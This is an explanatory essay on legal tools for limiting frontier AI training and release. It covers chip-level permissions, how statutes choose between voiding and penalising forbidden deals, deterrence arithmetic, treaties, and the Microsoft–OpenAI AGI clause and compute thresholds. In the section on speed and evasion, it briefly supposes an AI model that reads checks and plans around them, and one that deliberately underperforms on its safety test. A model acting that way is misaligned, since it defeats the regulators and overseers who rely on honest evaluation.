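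*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes giving each chip a fixed computing budget that an outside authority must renew. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers whether a software update could add signed, expiring permissions to chips already in use. The permissions could arrive on a physical drive, so a data centre wouldn't need an internet connection.

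None of this is ready to support a law. Ansari says chip off-switches still need research and development. He cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop chips that can meter their own computing, and another four years to get enough of them into use. Some proposals would require several governments to sign before a large run could start, but these have no prototype. For now, the practical substitute is for cloud companies to refuse service. Ansari notes that they already do this routinely, but customers can move to a provider in another country or buy their own machines.

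Even finished chips would control only the training done on them. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, worry that people could stockpile chips without the mechanism or manufacture them in secret. They expect small amounts of unregistered computing would always be available, though probably not enough to train the most powerful models. A government with its own chip factories could also go back to making ordinary chips.

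Model weights can also leave the controlled chips. Running a model takes far less computing than training it, so the weights can then run on hardware that would have been useless for the original training. The chips could encrypt the weights so that only other approved chips could read them, but Aarne and Petrie note that someone who wants to extract a model may need to break into only one device. The chips could therefore make unapproved training fail much more often, but they couldn't do much about a model once someone had extracted it.

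### Speed, borders, irreversibility and evasion

Rosenbacke and colleagues compare frontier AI with fifty older safeguards, including quarantine, football referees and product recalls. They conclude that each analogy fails somewhere, because AI moves too fast, crosses borders, has irreversible effects, or can read the check applied to it and plan around it. For example, peer review is too slow, and bank supervisors' authority ends at the border. Product recalls are a poor model because a developer can't recall published weights.

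They make this claim in a single paragraph with one example of each failure, so it is more a useful list than a proof about all fifty. It is also too broad in places. For example, a developer can withdraw a model offered only through hosted access if nobody has stolen a copy.

Irreversibility matters most to the question of validity. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that people control an irreversible decision only if they can prevent or constrain it beforehand. Their argument favours permission-locked chips and orders made before release over a later declaration that the release was invalid.

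A ruling that a release is void might also have little effect abroad. The Shelby County commissioners claimed authority over only one county in Tennessee, so a ruling there was enough to make their office useless. Alder's model would be useful in any country with the hardware to run it, and a foreign court might enforce contracts that Alder's home courts consider void.

Delay is a problem for every remedy that needs a court, including fines, but a late ruling on validity is especially harmful because many people may have relied on the release by then. If the ruling took as long as the one on the Shelby County bonds, it would come 17 years after the release.

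Evasion is a problem mainly when a release is valid only if the model passes a test. Legislators also try to get around checks, as Western Australia's government did when it tried to repeal a law that it lacked the votes to amend. The bills were still waiting for assent, so the judges could respond by reading "amend" more broadly. But a model that deliberately underperformed on its safety test could be in use around the world before anyone found out.

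## How older statutes choose between voiding an act and penalising it

Legislators have often had to decide what happens to a deal that a company had no right to make. Mergers are a good first example because, like the release of a model, they are much easier to prevent than to reverse. Once two companies have combined their staff and shared their secrets, they are hard to turn back into rivals.

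### Mergers that close too early

Large mergers in the EU need clearance from the European Commission, the EU's executive, before they go ahead. Under the main test in the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EC) No 139/2004* (2004), a merger is large if the companies' combined worldwide turnover exceeds €5 billion and at least two of them each turn over more than €250 million in the EU. Lawyers call merging without clearance "gun jumping".

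If companies complete a merger before the Commission has cleared it, Article 7(4) of the EU Merger Regulation makes the merger's validity "dependent on a decision" that the Commission hasn't made yet. The merger is valid if the Commission clears it and invalid if the Commission decides that it would significantly impede competition. If the companies have notified the merger and the Commission misses its deadlines (25 working days for a first look and usually another 90 for a full investigation), the merger counts as cleared. These deadlines don't begin to run until the companies notify the merger.

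In the preamble, the Council of the European Union wrote that "the validity of transactions must nevertheless be protected as much as necessary", in the interest of legal certainty. It had given the same reason in the previous version of the law (Council of the European Union, 1989). Article 7(4) therefore makes an exception for shares traded on a stock exchange, which keeps those trades valid unless the buyer and seller knew, or ought to have known, that they were breaking the rule. For example, a pensioner who unwittingly sold her shares to a bidder who bought them before the merger was cleared can keep the money.

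Invalidity alone doesn't separate two merged companies, so the Commission can order them to undo the merger, for example by selling the shares or assets. If a full reversal is impossible, it can order whatever comes closest. It can also fine a company up to 10 per cent of its turnover for merging before getting approval, whether deliberately or through negligence. A company that is slow to obey an order risks a further penalty of up to 5 per cent of its average daily turnover for each working day of delay.

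The Commission can fine a company for carrying out a merger before clearance even if it later clears the deal. It cleared the telecoms company Altice's purchase of PT Portugal in 2015, but in 2018 it fined Altice €124.5 million for acting on the deal too early, according to an article on JD Supra. More recently, in July 2026, it began investigating whether the furniture retailer XXXLutz had gone ahead with its purchase of a rival, Porta, without clearance, the law firm McGuireWoods reports.

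The Commission can also attach conditions and obligations to a clearance, and breaching them has different effects. Suppose it clears a merger on condition that the buyer sells a factory, and also obliges the buyer to file progress reports. If the buyer keeps the factory, the law treats the merger as never cleared. If the buyer only fails to file the reports, the clearance stands until the Commission revokes it. An AI statute could likewise make passing an outside test a condition of approval and reporting incidents an obligation. The Commission may also revoke a clearance that a company got by deceit. Under a similar rule for AI, Alder, the invented developer that lied about its computing, would keep its approval until a regulator revoked it, and everyone could see from the regulator's decision when the approval ended.

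The American Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 imposes a daily penalty on companies that complete a large deal without first notifying the government and waiting, but nothing in the Act makes the deal void. Foley & Lardner's *Hart-Scott-Rodino Reporting Threshold Increases by $7.5 Million After Latest Yearly Adjustment* (2026) gives the maximum penalty as $53,088 a day and predicted that it would rise with inflation. The White House budget office then cancelled the increase because a lapse in government funding had left it without the price data for October 2025 (OMB, *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*). At $53,088 a day, the penalty for a full year of violation is at most about $19.4 million.

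That is small compared with the value of the deals. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Oil Companies to Pay Record Civil Penalty for Violating Antitrust Pre-Transaction Notification* describes how Verdun agreed in July 2021 to buy another oil producer, EP, for $1.4 billion. Without waiting for the government's review, EP let Verdun and a sister company take over much of its daily business, and they stopped its planned drilling while the US was short of oil. The three companies agreed to pay $5.6 million, a record for this kind of violation and about 0.4 per cent of the purchase price. The penalty came more than three years later, too late to put any of the missing oil on the market.

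Daily penalties can grow large if a company breaks the rules repeatedly. The US government is suing the investment firm KKR for allegedly altering documents and failing to make filings, and A&O Shearman's *The toll of non-compliance* reports a maximum possible penalty of more than $650 million. Actual fines are far smaller. A&O Shearman counted 39 decisions on merger procedure in 2025 across the countries it surveyed, with fines totalling $62.7 million, an average of about $1.6 million per decision.

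The US government can still sue to break up a merger that harms competition, but it has to win on the merits. Until it does, banks and suppliers can deal with the merged company without worrying about whether the merger is legally valid.

### Unauthorised finance firms in Britain

In Britain, carrying on most kinds of financial business without authorisation or an exemption is a crime punishable by up to two years in prison. Under section 26 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, an agreement that an unauthorised firm makes in the course of such business is also "unenforceable against the other party" (quoted in 33 Bedford Row's *Money Lending Business*).

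Suppose an unauthorised firm sells Priya an investment for £20,000. She can keep it and enforce the agreement if it does well, or hand it back, recover her money and claim compensation for her loss if it does badly. The firm can't enforce the agreement against her. Section 27 extends this protection to some customers of authorised firms, when an unauthorised firm helped bring about the deal.

Under section 28 of the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000*, a court may still enforce the agreement, or let the firm keep the money, if that is "just and equitable". According to the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 Explanatory Notes*, the court has to consider whether a firm that broke the rule reasonably believed that it hadn't. A firm that took legal advice and got a difficult definition wrong therefore has a chance, while one that never checked probably doesn't.

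These sections let disappointed customers enforce the law. Assersohn (2017), in *Financial services law as a sword*, tells commercial litigators that such arguments "could deal a knock-out blow in a dispute". Some of these customers will be sophisticated investors who simply regret a bad bargain, which is one reason to give the court discretion.

The law treats authorised firms more leniently. If a firm permitted only to give investment advice also manages clients' money, section 20 allows its regulator to discipline it and some clients to sue for their losses, but the breach doesn't make any transaction void or unenforceable. Customers can look up whether a firm is authorised, but the exact limits of its permission are harder to follow. The regulator also has more influence over a firm that it already supervises and that wants to keep its authorisation.

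Under this approach, Alder's contracts would remain valid. Alder had approval but exceeded it, so it is more like the adviser who went beyond advising and managed money than the firm that never applied. A legislator could reasonably think this is far too lenient for a training run three times the permitted size.

Parliament has made an exception for credit agreements. Under section 26A of the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000*, an authorised firm that breached section 20 in making such an agreement cannot enforce it against the borrower. The Act also now excludes these agreements from the court's discretion under section 28, and a lender who wants to enforce one must apply to the regulator.

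### American securities law and the right to sue

Congress used stronger language in the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, which governs trading in shares and bonds. Under section 29(b), a contract that violates the Act "shall be void", but only as regards the rights of the violator and of anyone who later acquired rights under the contract knowing the facts. In *Mills v. Electric Auto-Lite* (1970), shareholders had approved a merger after receiving a misleading statement. The Supreme Court read "void" as voidable at the innocent party's choice, because it saw no point in undoing a contract the victim was happy with. Companies have since used the section to avoid paying unregistered brokers.

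The Investment Company Act of 1940, which covers investment funds, looks even stricter. *FS Credit Corp. v. Saba Capital Master Fund, Ltd* (2025), the notice in which the U.S. Supreme Court agreed to hear a dispute over the Act, quotes section 47(b), which makes a contract that violates the Act "unenforceable by either party". Once the parties have carried out some of the contract, a court "may not deny rescission", meaning it must undo what they did, unless denying rescission would be fairer and consistent with the Act's purposes.

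Saba, an activist investor, sued several funds under this section in 2023. It buys large stakes in funds that it thinks are doing badly and then pushes for changes. The funds it sued had adopted resolutions under a Maryland law that restricts the votes of very large shareholders, although the Act requires every share to have equal voting rights. Two lower courts agreed that the resolutions violated the Act.

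In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against Saba, without deciding whether the resolutions were lawful. Cleary Gottlieb's *U.S. Supreme Court Holds That Section 47(b) of the Investment Company Act* (2026) explains that the majority saw rescission as a remedy for people who already have a case in court. Section 47(b) governs what judges do in such a case but gives nobody the right to start one. Congress expressly allowed private lawsuits elsewhere in the Act and made the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) mainly responsible for enforcement.

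The words "shall be void" seem to have mattered a great deal. In 1979 the Court allowed investors to sue under a similar statute on investment advisers, which applied those words to forbidden contracts. Section 47(b) once contained them too, but Congress removed them in 1980. Section 29(b) of the 1934 Act still has them, which should help anyone suing under it, although the majority plainly dislikes implied rights to sue.

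An AI statute could fail in the same way. Suppose Congress made every contract for a forbidden release unenforceable and did nothing more. A customer whom the developer sued for unpaid fees could use the statute as a defence, but a customer who wanted a refund might be unable to sue without some other legal claim. The law firm Dechert notes that rescission under section 47(b) is still available in, for example, a lawsuit under state law. Legislators who want customers to be able to undo these contracts should expressly give them the right to sue.

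### Germany's default rule

Many statutes forbid an act but contain no rule on the contracts that result. Suárez, the Jesuit who separated wrongful acts from invalid ones, would have presumed that a private contract was valid. Under section 134 of the German Civil Code, by contrast, a transaction that violates a statutory prohibition is void unless the statute leads to a different conclusion.

German courts often rely on that last clause. If a shop sells someone a coat after the legal closing time, the sale is valid, because the law regulates opening hours and does not prohibit the sale of coats. A contract is usually void if the prohibition applies to both parties and valid if it applies to only one, but the purpose of the prohibition can outweigh this.

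Undeclared building work shows how harsh the rule can be. A woman paid €1,800 in cash, with no invoice, to have her driveway paved, and the paving was defective. In 2013 Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that the contract was void because both sides had meant to evade tax, so she couldn't make the builder fix it. In later cases the same court held that a builder couldn't claim payment for undeclared work and that a customer couldn't get her money back.

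A ban on releasing certain AI models would normally apply to the developer, not its customers. Under the rule of thumb, a German court might therefore uphold the customers' contracts if the statute didn't specify whether they were void. But this would leave the judge a lot of discretion, because the court could still hold the contracts void if it concluded that the ban would otherwise be pointless.

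### What pushes legislators one way or the other

| Rule | What happens to the deal | What else can happen |
|---|---|---|
| EU merger control | Validity depends on the Commission's decision; most stock-exchange trades are safe | Fines of up to 10% of turnover; an order to undo the merger |
| US pre-merger notification | Stands | Up to $53,088 a day; a separate lawsuit to break up the merger |
| UK, unauthorised firm | The firm can't enforce it without special permission; the customer can | Prison |
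| UK, authorised firm outside its permission | Stands, except for some credit agreements | Discipline by the regulator; some claims for losses |
| US Securities Exchange Act, section 29(b) | The innocent party can cancel it | Action by the SEC |
| US Investment Company Act, section 47(b) | Neither party can enforce it unless a court finds that fairer | Action by the SEC |
| German Civil Code, section 134 | Void unless the statute points the other way | Whatever the statute provides |

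Legislators seem most willing to interfere with a contract when one party is clearly the victim. They then usually let the victim choose whether to keep the contract, as with Priya's investment. That choice also affects who reports the violation. Priya has a reason to expose the firm that sold to her, because she can get her £20,000 back. The woman with the driveway gained nothing by going to court, and doing so publicised her own tax evasion. If an AI statute made contracts void for both sides, a company that had come to depend on a forbidden model would have good reason not to report it.

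Concern for certainty is a reason to penalise a forbidden deal rather than void it, especially when many outsiders rely on the deal. Shares can change hands several times in a day, and unwinding every sale that followed a forbidden one would cause chaos. Voiding the release of a model would cause similar chaos if other companies had built products on it for their own customers.

Ease of proof also matters, but it doesn't always favour the same treatment. A customer can show that a firm was unauthorised by checking a register, so Parliament could safely attach a drastic consequence to that fact. The date of a merger is often just as easy to prove, yet Congress chose a daily penalty. It takes an investigation to establish whether a merger harms competition, so the EU has the Commission decide that first.

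### A small model of deterrence

A very simple version of the economist Gary Becker's 1968 analysis of crime, which compares expected costs and benefits, shows how large a fine must be to deter a developer. The developer gains G from a forbidden release. The authorities catch the developer with probability p, and if they do, it pays a fine F but keeps its gain. If the developer cares only about its average profit, the fine deters it only if pF is greater than G.

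As an invented example, suppose a developer's gain from going ahead (G) is $500 million and the chance of being fined (p) is 40 per cent. The fine must then be more than $1.25 billion to deter it. But suppose also that the law caps fines at 10 per cent of turnover, as EU merger law does (the EU AI Act also ties its maximum fines to turnover), and that the developer turns over $6 billion a year. The largest possible fine is then $600 million, which costs the developer $240 million on average. That is less than its gain, so it goes ahead.

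Now suppose that a share s of the gain, here 60 per cent or $300 million, comes from contracts that the developer can't enforce. The developer loses this money if customers stop paying, which happens with probability q. The law now deters the release if pF + qsG is greater than G.

| | Expected fine | Expected loss on contracts | Total | Deterred from a $500 million gain? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine only | $240 million | $0 | $240 million | No |
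| Customers stop paying only if the authorities catch the developer (q = 40%) | $240 million | $120 million | $360 million | No |
| Customers certainly stop paying (q = 100%) | $240 million | $300 million | $540 million | Yes |

With these numbers, q has to be above about 87 per cent. That is a lot to expect of customers who like the model and want to keep using it. A right to a refund, like the one in section 26 of the British Act, would also let customers reclaim fees paid in advance, such as those Alder's subscribers paid. For free open weights, s is close to zero, so the fine has to provide nearly all the deterrence.

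Larger penalties can't easily make up for low odds of getting caught. Even if the authorities could take the whole $500 million and impose the maximum fine, the developer's expected loss would be 40 per cent of $1.1 billion, or $440 million, so the release would still be profitable.

Companies do weigh fines against the cost of complying. The American gene-sequencing company Illumina completed its purchase of Grail, which makes a blood test for cancer, in August 2021 while the European Commission was still reviewing the deal. The Commission fined it €432 million in 2023, saying Illumina had weighed the risk of a fine against the large fee it would owe Grail if the deal fell through. The EU's highest court ruled in 2024 that the Commission had never had the power to review the merger, and the Commission withdrew the fine, but by then Illumina had already given up Grail.

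The model leaves out bad publicity and prison, which can deter managers who are willing to risk the company's money. It also assumes that someone can estimate G. A developer that expects that the first company with a new ability will dominate the industry might value the release at far more than any fine it could pay.

### Treaties

A state that breaks a treaty commits a wrong, but the treaty normally stays in force, though the other parties may suspend or end it after a serious breach. Treaties are invalid only in a few extreme cases. Under Article 53 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), a treaty is void if, when states concluded it, it conflicted with a peremptory norm, meaning a rule that no state may contract out of, such as the ban on genocide. This rule applies only to treaties, so it wouldn't void a training run that broke a valid AI treaty. Proposals for AI treaties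 concentrate on withdrawal and on detecting violations. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) imagines that China and the NATO countries have signed a treaty capping the computing used for training, and expects reputation to be the main reason to comply. He surveyed earlier arms-control and environmental treaties and found none with specific criteria for ending the whole treaty; they mostly cover withdrawal by a single state. He recommends allowing withdrawal in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, about the time the fastest frontier data centre took to build. He notes that the United Nations doesn't recognise North Korea's withdrawal from the nuclear non-proliferation treaty as legitimate, but North Korea has nuclear weapons anyway.

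The chance of detection, p in the model above, could be very low for states that cheat on limits to AI research. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites a finding that about half the new techniques behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took less computing power to develop than eight H100 chips provide. He knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. He lists 28 ways to make detection more likely, including inspectors who work full-time inside AI companies, as inspectors have done at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. He also suggests rewarding whistleblowers, as the SEC does. It pays them 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

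## Contracts that limit training and release

Companies can limit AI training by contract without waiting for a legislature or a treaty. Microsoft and OpenAI have done so since Microsoft began investing in OpenAI in 2019, through agreements that restricted what Microsoft could build and how long it could use OpenAI's technology. The two companies have handled their disagreements by renegotiating, and few similar terms have reached a court. The agreements are therefore good evidence of which terms companies will accept, but they give little indication of what a judge would order.

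### Conditions and promises

A contract can make a right depend on an event, which lawyers call a condition. It can also contain a promise, which is a duty whose violation leads to a remedy.

Suppose Maya agrees to buy a house for $400,000 on condition that a bank approves her mortgage by 1 June. If the bank turns her down, she doesn't have to buy, and the seller can't claim damages, because she never promised that the bank would agree. The contract was valid, but her duty to pay never arose. Maya probably did promise to apply for the mortgage, though. If she changes her mind about the house and never applies, she has broken that promise, and a court won't let her use the missing approval as an excuse.

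Conditions can also end rights that people already have. A caretaker might have the right to live in a flat for as long as he works in the building. If he resigns, the right ends, even though he did nothing wrong.

A drafter can often write the same requirement as either a condition or a promise. Suppose Alder, the fictional developer, wants Brook, the cloud company that bought a copy of its model, to pass a security audit every year. If passing is a condition of Brook's licence and Brook fails, the licence ends and Brook has to stop using the model. If Brook has only promised to pass, it can keep using the model but owes Alder for any loss the failure causes. Alder may still be able to end the contract if the failure is serious enough, but it has to decide to do so, and Brook may dispute how serious the failure was.

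Conditions can be harsh, so courts tend to read an unclear term as a promise. In *Jacob & Youngs v. Kent* (1921), a builder built a country house in New York for about $77,000. The contract required pipe made by Reading, but the builder carelessly used other brands of the same quality. The owner refused to pay the last $3,483. Judge Benjamin Cardozo treated the pipe clause as a promise, so the owner had to pay, minus any difference in the house's value, which was close to nothing. Cardozo added that parties can create a condition if they word it clearly enough.

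### The AGI clause

In 2019 OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. The companies' contract, which became public in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work" (*Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed*, 2026).

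According to The Decoder's *Microsoft is reportedly barred from building its own AGI until 2030*, OpenAI could cut off Microsoft's access to its technology if OpenAI's board determined that the company had built AGI. The aim was to prevent one profit-driven company from having sole control of a technology that might change the world.

Accounts differ on how much Microsoft would have lost if OpenAI's board had decided that the company had reached AGI. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, writes that Microsoft's commercial rights would have been "null and void". Ticong (2025), in *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance*, reports that Microsoft could have kept using existing models and risked losing only later ones. On either account, "void" is a loose description, because the licence would have been valid until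 the board's decision.

The AGI clause was a condition, since neither company promised to avoid building AGI, and building it was OpenAI's declared mission. The condition depended on the board's decision that OpenAI had built AGI, so if OpenAI had built it and the board had not declared it, Microsoft would have kept its rights. If OpenAI was free to leave Microsoft's access in place after that decision, as The Decoder's account suggests, the clause worked more like seventeen-year-old Ruth's right to cancel the sale of her car.

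In 2023, when Microsoft invested another $10 billion, the companies added a second test called "Sufficient AGI". The Decoder reports that Microsoft's exclusive rights would end if OpenAI's board determined that the company's AI could generate the maximum profits its investors were entitled to. Microsoft's share of those profits was then $92 billion. The board would have had to make a forecast, because the AI only had to be capable of earning the money. Microsoft had to approve the board's method, but apparently not its conclusion.

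The figure in dollars depends on a forecast, so it keeps much of the vagueness of "most economically valuable work", even though it looks more precise. The two chief executives already disagreed sharply about AGI. Sam Altman of OpenAI suggested that it was near, while Microsoft's Satya Nadella dismissed such talk as hype and proposed a different test, growth of 10 per cent a year in the world economy.

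If the board had declared AGI, Microsoft could have challenged the declaration in court. When a condition depends on one party's judgement, American courts generally require that party to judge honestly, at minimum. A judge could then have asked what the directors believed and why, without deciding whether a machine outperforms people at most work.

### The ban on Microsoft's own AGI

Microsoft also accepted limits on its own training. The Decoder, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the contract barred Microsoft from developing its own AGI until 2030. Goldman and Kahn (2025) add in *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for ‘superintelligence’* that the agreement capped the computing power Microsoft could use to train a model. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, told them that "for a company of our scale, that's a big limitation".

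Ticong describes a narrower ban, on developing AGI with OpenAI's research. Bloomberg's *Microsoft to Pursue Superintelligence After OpenAI Deal* (2025) reports that Microsoft had agreed not to pursue AGI, which supports the wider ban. The cap on training also fits the wider ban better if it applied to every model Microsoft trained, as Suleyman's complaint implies.

As reported, the ban and the cap were both promises. If Microsoft had secretly trained a larger model, the model would have worked and Microsoft would have owned it, but OpenAI could have sued for breach.

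Microsoft might have replied that the ban was void. California's code voids contracts that restrain a lawful trade, but in *Ixchel Pharma v. Biogen* (2020) the state's supreme court held that a restraint between two businesses is void only if it harms competition on balance. A promise by one of the world's largest technology companies to stay out of a new industry could at least be challenged on that ground, wherever California law or similar antitrust rules apply. If the challenge succeeded, the court would strike down the limit and leave the training lawful.

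### What changed in October 2025

By 2025 OpenAI wanted to turn its commercial arm into a more ordinary company, and it needed Microsoft's consent. Microsoft wanted the AGI clause removed and, according to The Decoder, used its veto as leverage. In October the two companies signed a new agreement, which OpenAI (2025) summarised in *The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership*.

OpenAI could still declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would now have to verify the declaration. The summary didn't identify the panel's members or explain how the companies would choose them.

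Microsoft would also have lost less than before from a verified declaration of AGI. It would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, even after AGI. Its rights to research, meaning the confidential methods behind the models, would end when the panel verified AGI or at the end of 2030, whichever came first. OpenAI would also stop paying Microsoft a share of its revenue when the panel verified AGI. Microsoft told investors that its exclusive rights would last "until AGI or through 2030".

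Microsoft became free to pursue AGI alone or with other companies. In June 2026, Suleyman told VentureBeat that Microsoft had gained this freedom about six months earlier (*Microsoft AI chief says company was “set free” from OpenAI*, 2026). His team had just released seven models of its own.

One limit on training remained. If Microsoft used OpenAI's intellectual property to develop AGI before OpenAI declared AGI, the models would be subject to "compute thresholds". OpenAI gave no figure but said the thresholds were significantly larger than the size of the systems then used to train leading models.

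A ceiling like that can soon limit training. If it were ten times the largest training run of October 2025, and the largest runs grew fourfold each year, they would reach it by the middle of 2027, after about 1.7 years (log 10 ÷ log 4).

The October agreement also limited release. OpenAI announced that it could now publish the weights of models that "meet requisite capability criteria", again without giving the criteria. If it published a model that didn't meet them, Microsoft would presumably have a claim for breach.

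### Did the compute thresholds survive April 2026?

In February 2026 the companies said in a joint statement that the contractual definition of AGI, and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had achieved it, had not changed (OpenAI 2026). They amended the contract two months later.

OpenAI and Microsoft renegotiated because of a different limit on release. OpenAI had promised to offer some of its services only through Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, but then agreed to let Amazon's cloud distribute Frontier, OpenAI's platform for running teams of AI agents. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reports that Microsoft worried this could break the Azure contract. Microsoft hinted at a dispute but took no legal action, according to *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* (Foley, 2026). The amendment allowed OpenAI to sell all its products through any cloud company.

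*The next phase of the Microsoft OpenAI partnership* (OpenAI, 2026) does not mention AGI or the panel. Microsoft's licence to models and products would run to 2032 but would no longer be exclusive. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would continue until 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison and Foley both take that phrase to mean the AGI clause is gone.

Strictly, the phrase covers only the payments, but the other changes support their conclusion. In October, AGI still determined when four things would end: Microsoft's exclusive licence, Azure's exclusive right to offer OpenAI's API, OpenAI's payments, and Microsoft's research rights. The April amendment ended both kinds of exclusivity at once and gave the payments a fixed end date. Only the research rights could still depend on AGI, and the announcement didn't cover them.

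The announcement didn't mention the compute thresholds either, so it doesn't show whether they survived. An amendment normally leaves in place any term it doesn't change, which suggests they did. But the thresholds applied only until OpenAI declared AGI. If the companies abolished the declaration, they would have needed to give the thresholds a new end point or drop them.

Suleyman's comments to VentureBeat don't settle the matter, because the freedom he described dates from the previous autumn. The thresholds may not affect his current models anyway, because they applied only to models built with OpenAI's intellectual property, and he says his team trains its reasoning models from scratch, without distilling other companies' models. OpenAI would find that hard to check, though, because Microsoft has had access to OpenAI's confidential methods for years.

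The table classifies the main terms as the companies and reporters have described them.

| Term | What it did | Type |
|---|---|---|
| AGI clause (2019) | Let OpenAI end Microsoft's access once its board declared AGI | Condition |
| "Sufficient AGI" (2023) | Ended Microsoft's exclusive rights once the board found that the AI could earn enough | Condition |
| Ban on Microsoft's own AGI, and cap on its training (until October 2025) | Forbade Microsoft to build certain models | Promise |
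| Research rights (October 2025) | Ended when the panel verified AGI, or after 2030 | Condition, with a fixed end date |
| OpenAI's payments (October 2025) | Ended when the panel verified AGI; since April 2026 they end in 2030 | Condition, later a fixed end date |
| Compute thresholds (October 2025) | Limited models that Microsoft built with OpenAI's technology | Promise, limit on the licence, or both |
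| Criteria for open weights (October 2025) | Limited which models OpenAI could publish | Probably a promise |

The research rights and the payments were the clearest examples of things that would end automatically, but only once the panel reached a decision or 2030 arrived, whichever came first. None of the terms made a trained model or its release void.

### When breaking a licence becomes infringement

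The compute thresholds are hard to classify because a licence can either permit some uses and not others, or permit a use in return for a promise. The difference matters because copyright owners can sue anyone who copies their work without permission, even someone with whom they have no contract. In the United States, a court can award up to $150,000 for each registered work that someone wilfully infringes, without proof of loss. Someone who only breaks a promise usually owes only compensation for the loss the breach caused.

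The American case *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008) was about software for model trains. Robert Jacobsen ran a group that gave away a program called DecoderPro. Its licence let anyone copy and change the program "provided that" they met certain requirements, such as explaining what they had changed. Matthew Katzer's company copied DecoderPro files into a commercial product and left out the authors' names and other required information.

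The trial judge thought this was at most a breach of contract. The Federal Circuit, a US appeals court, disagreed, holding that "provided that" normally creates a condition under California law. Katzer therefore had no permission to copy the files unless he met the requirements, and he could be liable for copyright infringement. The court also rejected the idea that the authors had lost nothing because they charged nothing, reasoning that a free program can build a reputation and attract people who improve it.

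When the case returned to the trial judge, he still refused to grant a preliminary injunction, because Jacobsen hadn't shown that he was likely to suffer irreparable harm. The two sides settled in 2010, and Katzer agreed to pay $100,000 and to stop using the files.

In *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010), the court reached the opposite result. The terms of use for Blizzard's online game World of Warcraft banned bots. Michael Donnelly's company, MDY, sold a bot called Glider that played the game's early levels while the player was away. By September 2008, MDY had sold about 120,000 licences. Blizzard argued that players who used Glider lost their permission to run the game, and so infringed its copyright each time their computers copied the game into memory. It also argued that MDY was liable for helping them.

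The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that the ban on bots was a promise. It also laid down a more general requirement. Breaking a licence term is infringement only if the forbidden act involves something that copyright reserves to the owner, such as copying or distributing the work. Otherwise a software company could turn any behaviour it disliked into infringement by banning it in the terms. (Blizzard still won part of the case under a separate law, because Glider evaded the software that Blizzard used to detect bots.)

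AI developers write limits both as conditions and as promises. Meta's 2024 licence for Llama 3, a family of open-weight models, gave no rights to companies that had more than 700 million monthly users when Meta released the models, unless Meta granted those rights separately. This limit worked as a condition. Under the same licence, users "will not" use the models' outputs to improve other large language models, which reads like a promise. Meta relaxed that rule in the next version.

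Under *MDY*, a ban on using a model for scams would probably support only a contract claim, even if the licence called it a condition, because copyright doesn't give anyone control over scams. A condition on passing copies of the weights to others is much more likely to support a copyright claim, provided that copyright covers the weights. If OpenAI licensed its code only for training runs below a compute threshold, Microsoft would be copying the code without permission in any larger run. If Microsoft only promised to stay below the threshold, OpenAI would have a contract claim.

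### Do developers own anything to license?

All of this assumes the developer has a copyright. In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024), Stanford law professor Mark Lemley and Princeton computer scientist Peter Henderson argue that it often doesn't. American copyright protects only what human authors create, but an algorithm sets a model's weights during training, and the model generates its outputs. If nobody owns a copyright in the weights, someone who downloads them doesn't need a copyright licence, and breaking the licence's conditions can't be infringement.

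The copyright claim to outputs is weaker still, since OpenAI's terms assign to the user whatever rights OpenAI has in them. The same terms forbid using outputs to develop competing models, but OpenAI can't easily sue a user who does so for infringing a copyright it has given away, even if that copyright existed.

A developer could sue for breach of contract instead. Lemley and Henderson think this could also be difficult, because US copyright law overrides state-law claims that are equivalent to copyright claims. They think bans on competing models are more vulnerable than bans on harmful uses, and that laws against hacking and bypassing technical locks give developers limited help. When they wrote, developers had suspended some accounts, but Lemley and Henderson knew of no developer that had sought damages or an injunction for breach of such terms.

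They would mostly welcome this result, because strict terms can deter honest safety researchers and protect large companies from competition. They accept that developers would lose a tool against misuse, but they want legislatures to decide which uses of AI to forbid.

A contract can protect things that copyright doesn't. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), a graduate student bought a telephone directory on CD-ROM under a licence that banned commercial use, then sold access to the listings online. The court assumed that copyright didn't cover the listings but enforced the licence. It reasoned that a contract, unlike copyright, binds only the people who agree to it.

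Other courts have been less willing to enforce such terms. The lyrics website Genius, which didn't own the copyright in the songs, sued Google for copying its transcriptions in breach of its terms of service. In 2022 a federal appeals court in New York held that copyright law overrode the claim. A developer's chances may therefore depend on where it sues.

Developers can also argue that weights reflect human choices about data, design and training, just as photographers own their pictures even though a machine records the light. But a photographer can usually foresee the result, while no engineer chooses the value of a particular weight. Developers might win some protection for some models this way, but a regulator shouldn't rely on it.

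Developers who keep their weights private are in a stronger position, because trade secret law can protect valuable confidential information whether or not it has an author. Developers who offer only hosted access can also suspend a user without going to court. Lemley and Henderson's argument therefore most weakens licences on open weights, because the developer has made the weights public and can't cut off anyone's access to them.

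### What a court could order, and against whom

If Microsoft had broken its old promise and trained a model above the cap, OpenAI could have claimed damages, but it would have had to prove its loss with reasonable certainty. It might have pointed to customers who switched to Microsoft's model, or to the fee it would have charged for permission. Danger to the public would not have increased the damages, because contract damages compensate the other party.

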